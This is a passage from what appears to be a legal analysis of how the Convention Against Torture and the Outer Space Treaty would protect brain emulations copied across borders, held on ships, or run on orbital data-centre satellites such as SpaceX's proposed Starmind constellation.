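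Article 3 is of limited help because it bans states from deporting people into danger of torture, and a company that moves its own files is not a state. But an official may still be involved, and the Committee Against Torture's rule on transfers to institutions known to torture also covers officials who only permit a transfer. A judge who lifts an order freezing the server, knowing that the company plans to send the emulation to such an institution, has permitted the transfer. An official who licenses the export of the file may have permitted it too.

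The police could breach Article 3 themselves if they seized a sealed copy of an emulation and sent it to a foreign prosecutor as evidence. They would be delivering a person into another state's custody, even though a copy also stayed in Reykjavik. The drafters had no reason to consider someone who could be deported and also remain, but the copy that arrives can be tortured like any other deportee. The police should therefore apply the Committee against Torture's usual test and refuse the request if the risk is "foreseeable, personal, present and real". A promise of good treatment from the other government would not remove that duty. The Committee also says that states should not send torture victims who need rehabilitation to a country that cannot provide it. For an emulation, the receiving country would need people competent to run it safely. The police could often avoid the problem by sending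 only the logs.

The company might instead leave one copy running in Iceland and another in Canada. Once their experiences differ, there are two victims, and each state has to protect the one on its own territory. Rescuing the copy in Iceland does not protect the copy in Canada, but it gives Iceland strong evidence that the second copy is in danger, since the same company is holding a nearly identical person, perhaps under the same technician. When the Icelandic police pass on this evidence, Canadian officials have reasonable grounds for suspicion under paragraph 18 of General Comment No. 2.

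Some operators might keep the two copies exactly synchronized so that one can take over if the other fails. People could then dispute whether two people are in pain or one person's pain is being computed twice. Neither government should be able to use this uncertainty to avoid responsibility. If Iceland pauses its copy, the pain continues in Canada, so Canada still has pain to prevent.

### Servers at sea and in orbit

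A company could put its server on a ship in international waters. The state where the ship is registered would then have jurisdiction, and this is one point on which the United States agrees with the Committee. The company could choose a registry that makes few checks. The largest registries, in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, belong to states that have joined the Convention, but their inspectors would have to travel far to reach the ship. When the ship enters a port, the port's government also has jurisdiction and can send police aboard.

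Servers in orbit are now a nearer prospect. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a constellation of up to a million data-centre satellites. According to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, this is the first American authorisation of its kind, and the satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. SpaceX must have the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

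SpaceX may never launch the full fleet. Canales (2026) argues in *Starmind* that limits on launches, cooling and chip life point to a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX says its goal needs thousands of launches a year, and regulators have approved or cleared about 145 a year for its Starship rocket. Canales used to work for Viasat, which petitioned against the plan, but the gap between those two figures is hard to dispute. Even a pilot fleet could hold emulations, though no one has made any.

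Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space. A 1975 convention allows only a launching state to register it, meaning a state that launches the object, arranges the launch or provides the territory or facility for it. A company therefore has less choice of registering state than a shipowner has. The Committee's list in paragraph 16 mentions ships and aircraft but not spacecraft. Since the list also covers any other area under a state's effective control, a registered satellite should fall within it.

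An emulation in orbit might have a better legal position than one in Iceland. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision". Lawyers disagree about whether everything a private satellite operator does therefore counts as an act of the state. Even if it does, the technician would not necessarily be acting in an official capacity under Article 1 of the Convention Against Torture.

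The duty of continuing supervision is more useful, because it could supply the legal responsibility to intervene that the American definition of acquiescence requires. Few governments have accepted such a responsibility for private servers on the ground, but they already have a general duty to supervise what their companies do in space. A regulator who received credible reports about a satellite could not easily say that the government had no responsibility for what was on it. Police cannot board the satellite, but the company has to control it by radio, so they can serve whoever runs the ground station with a court order to pause the emulation.
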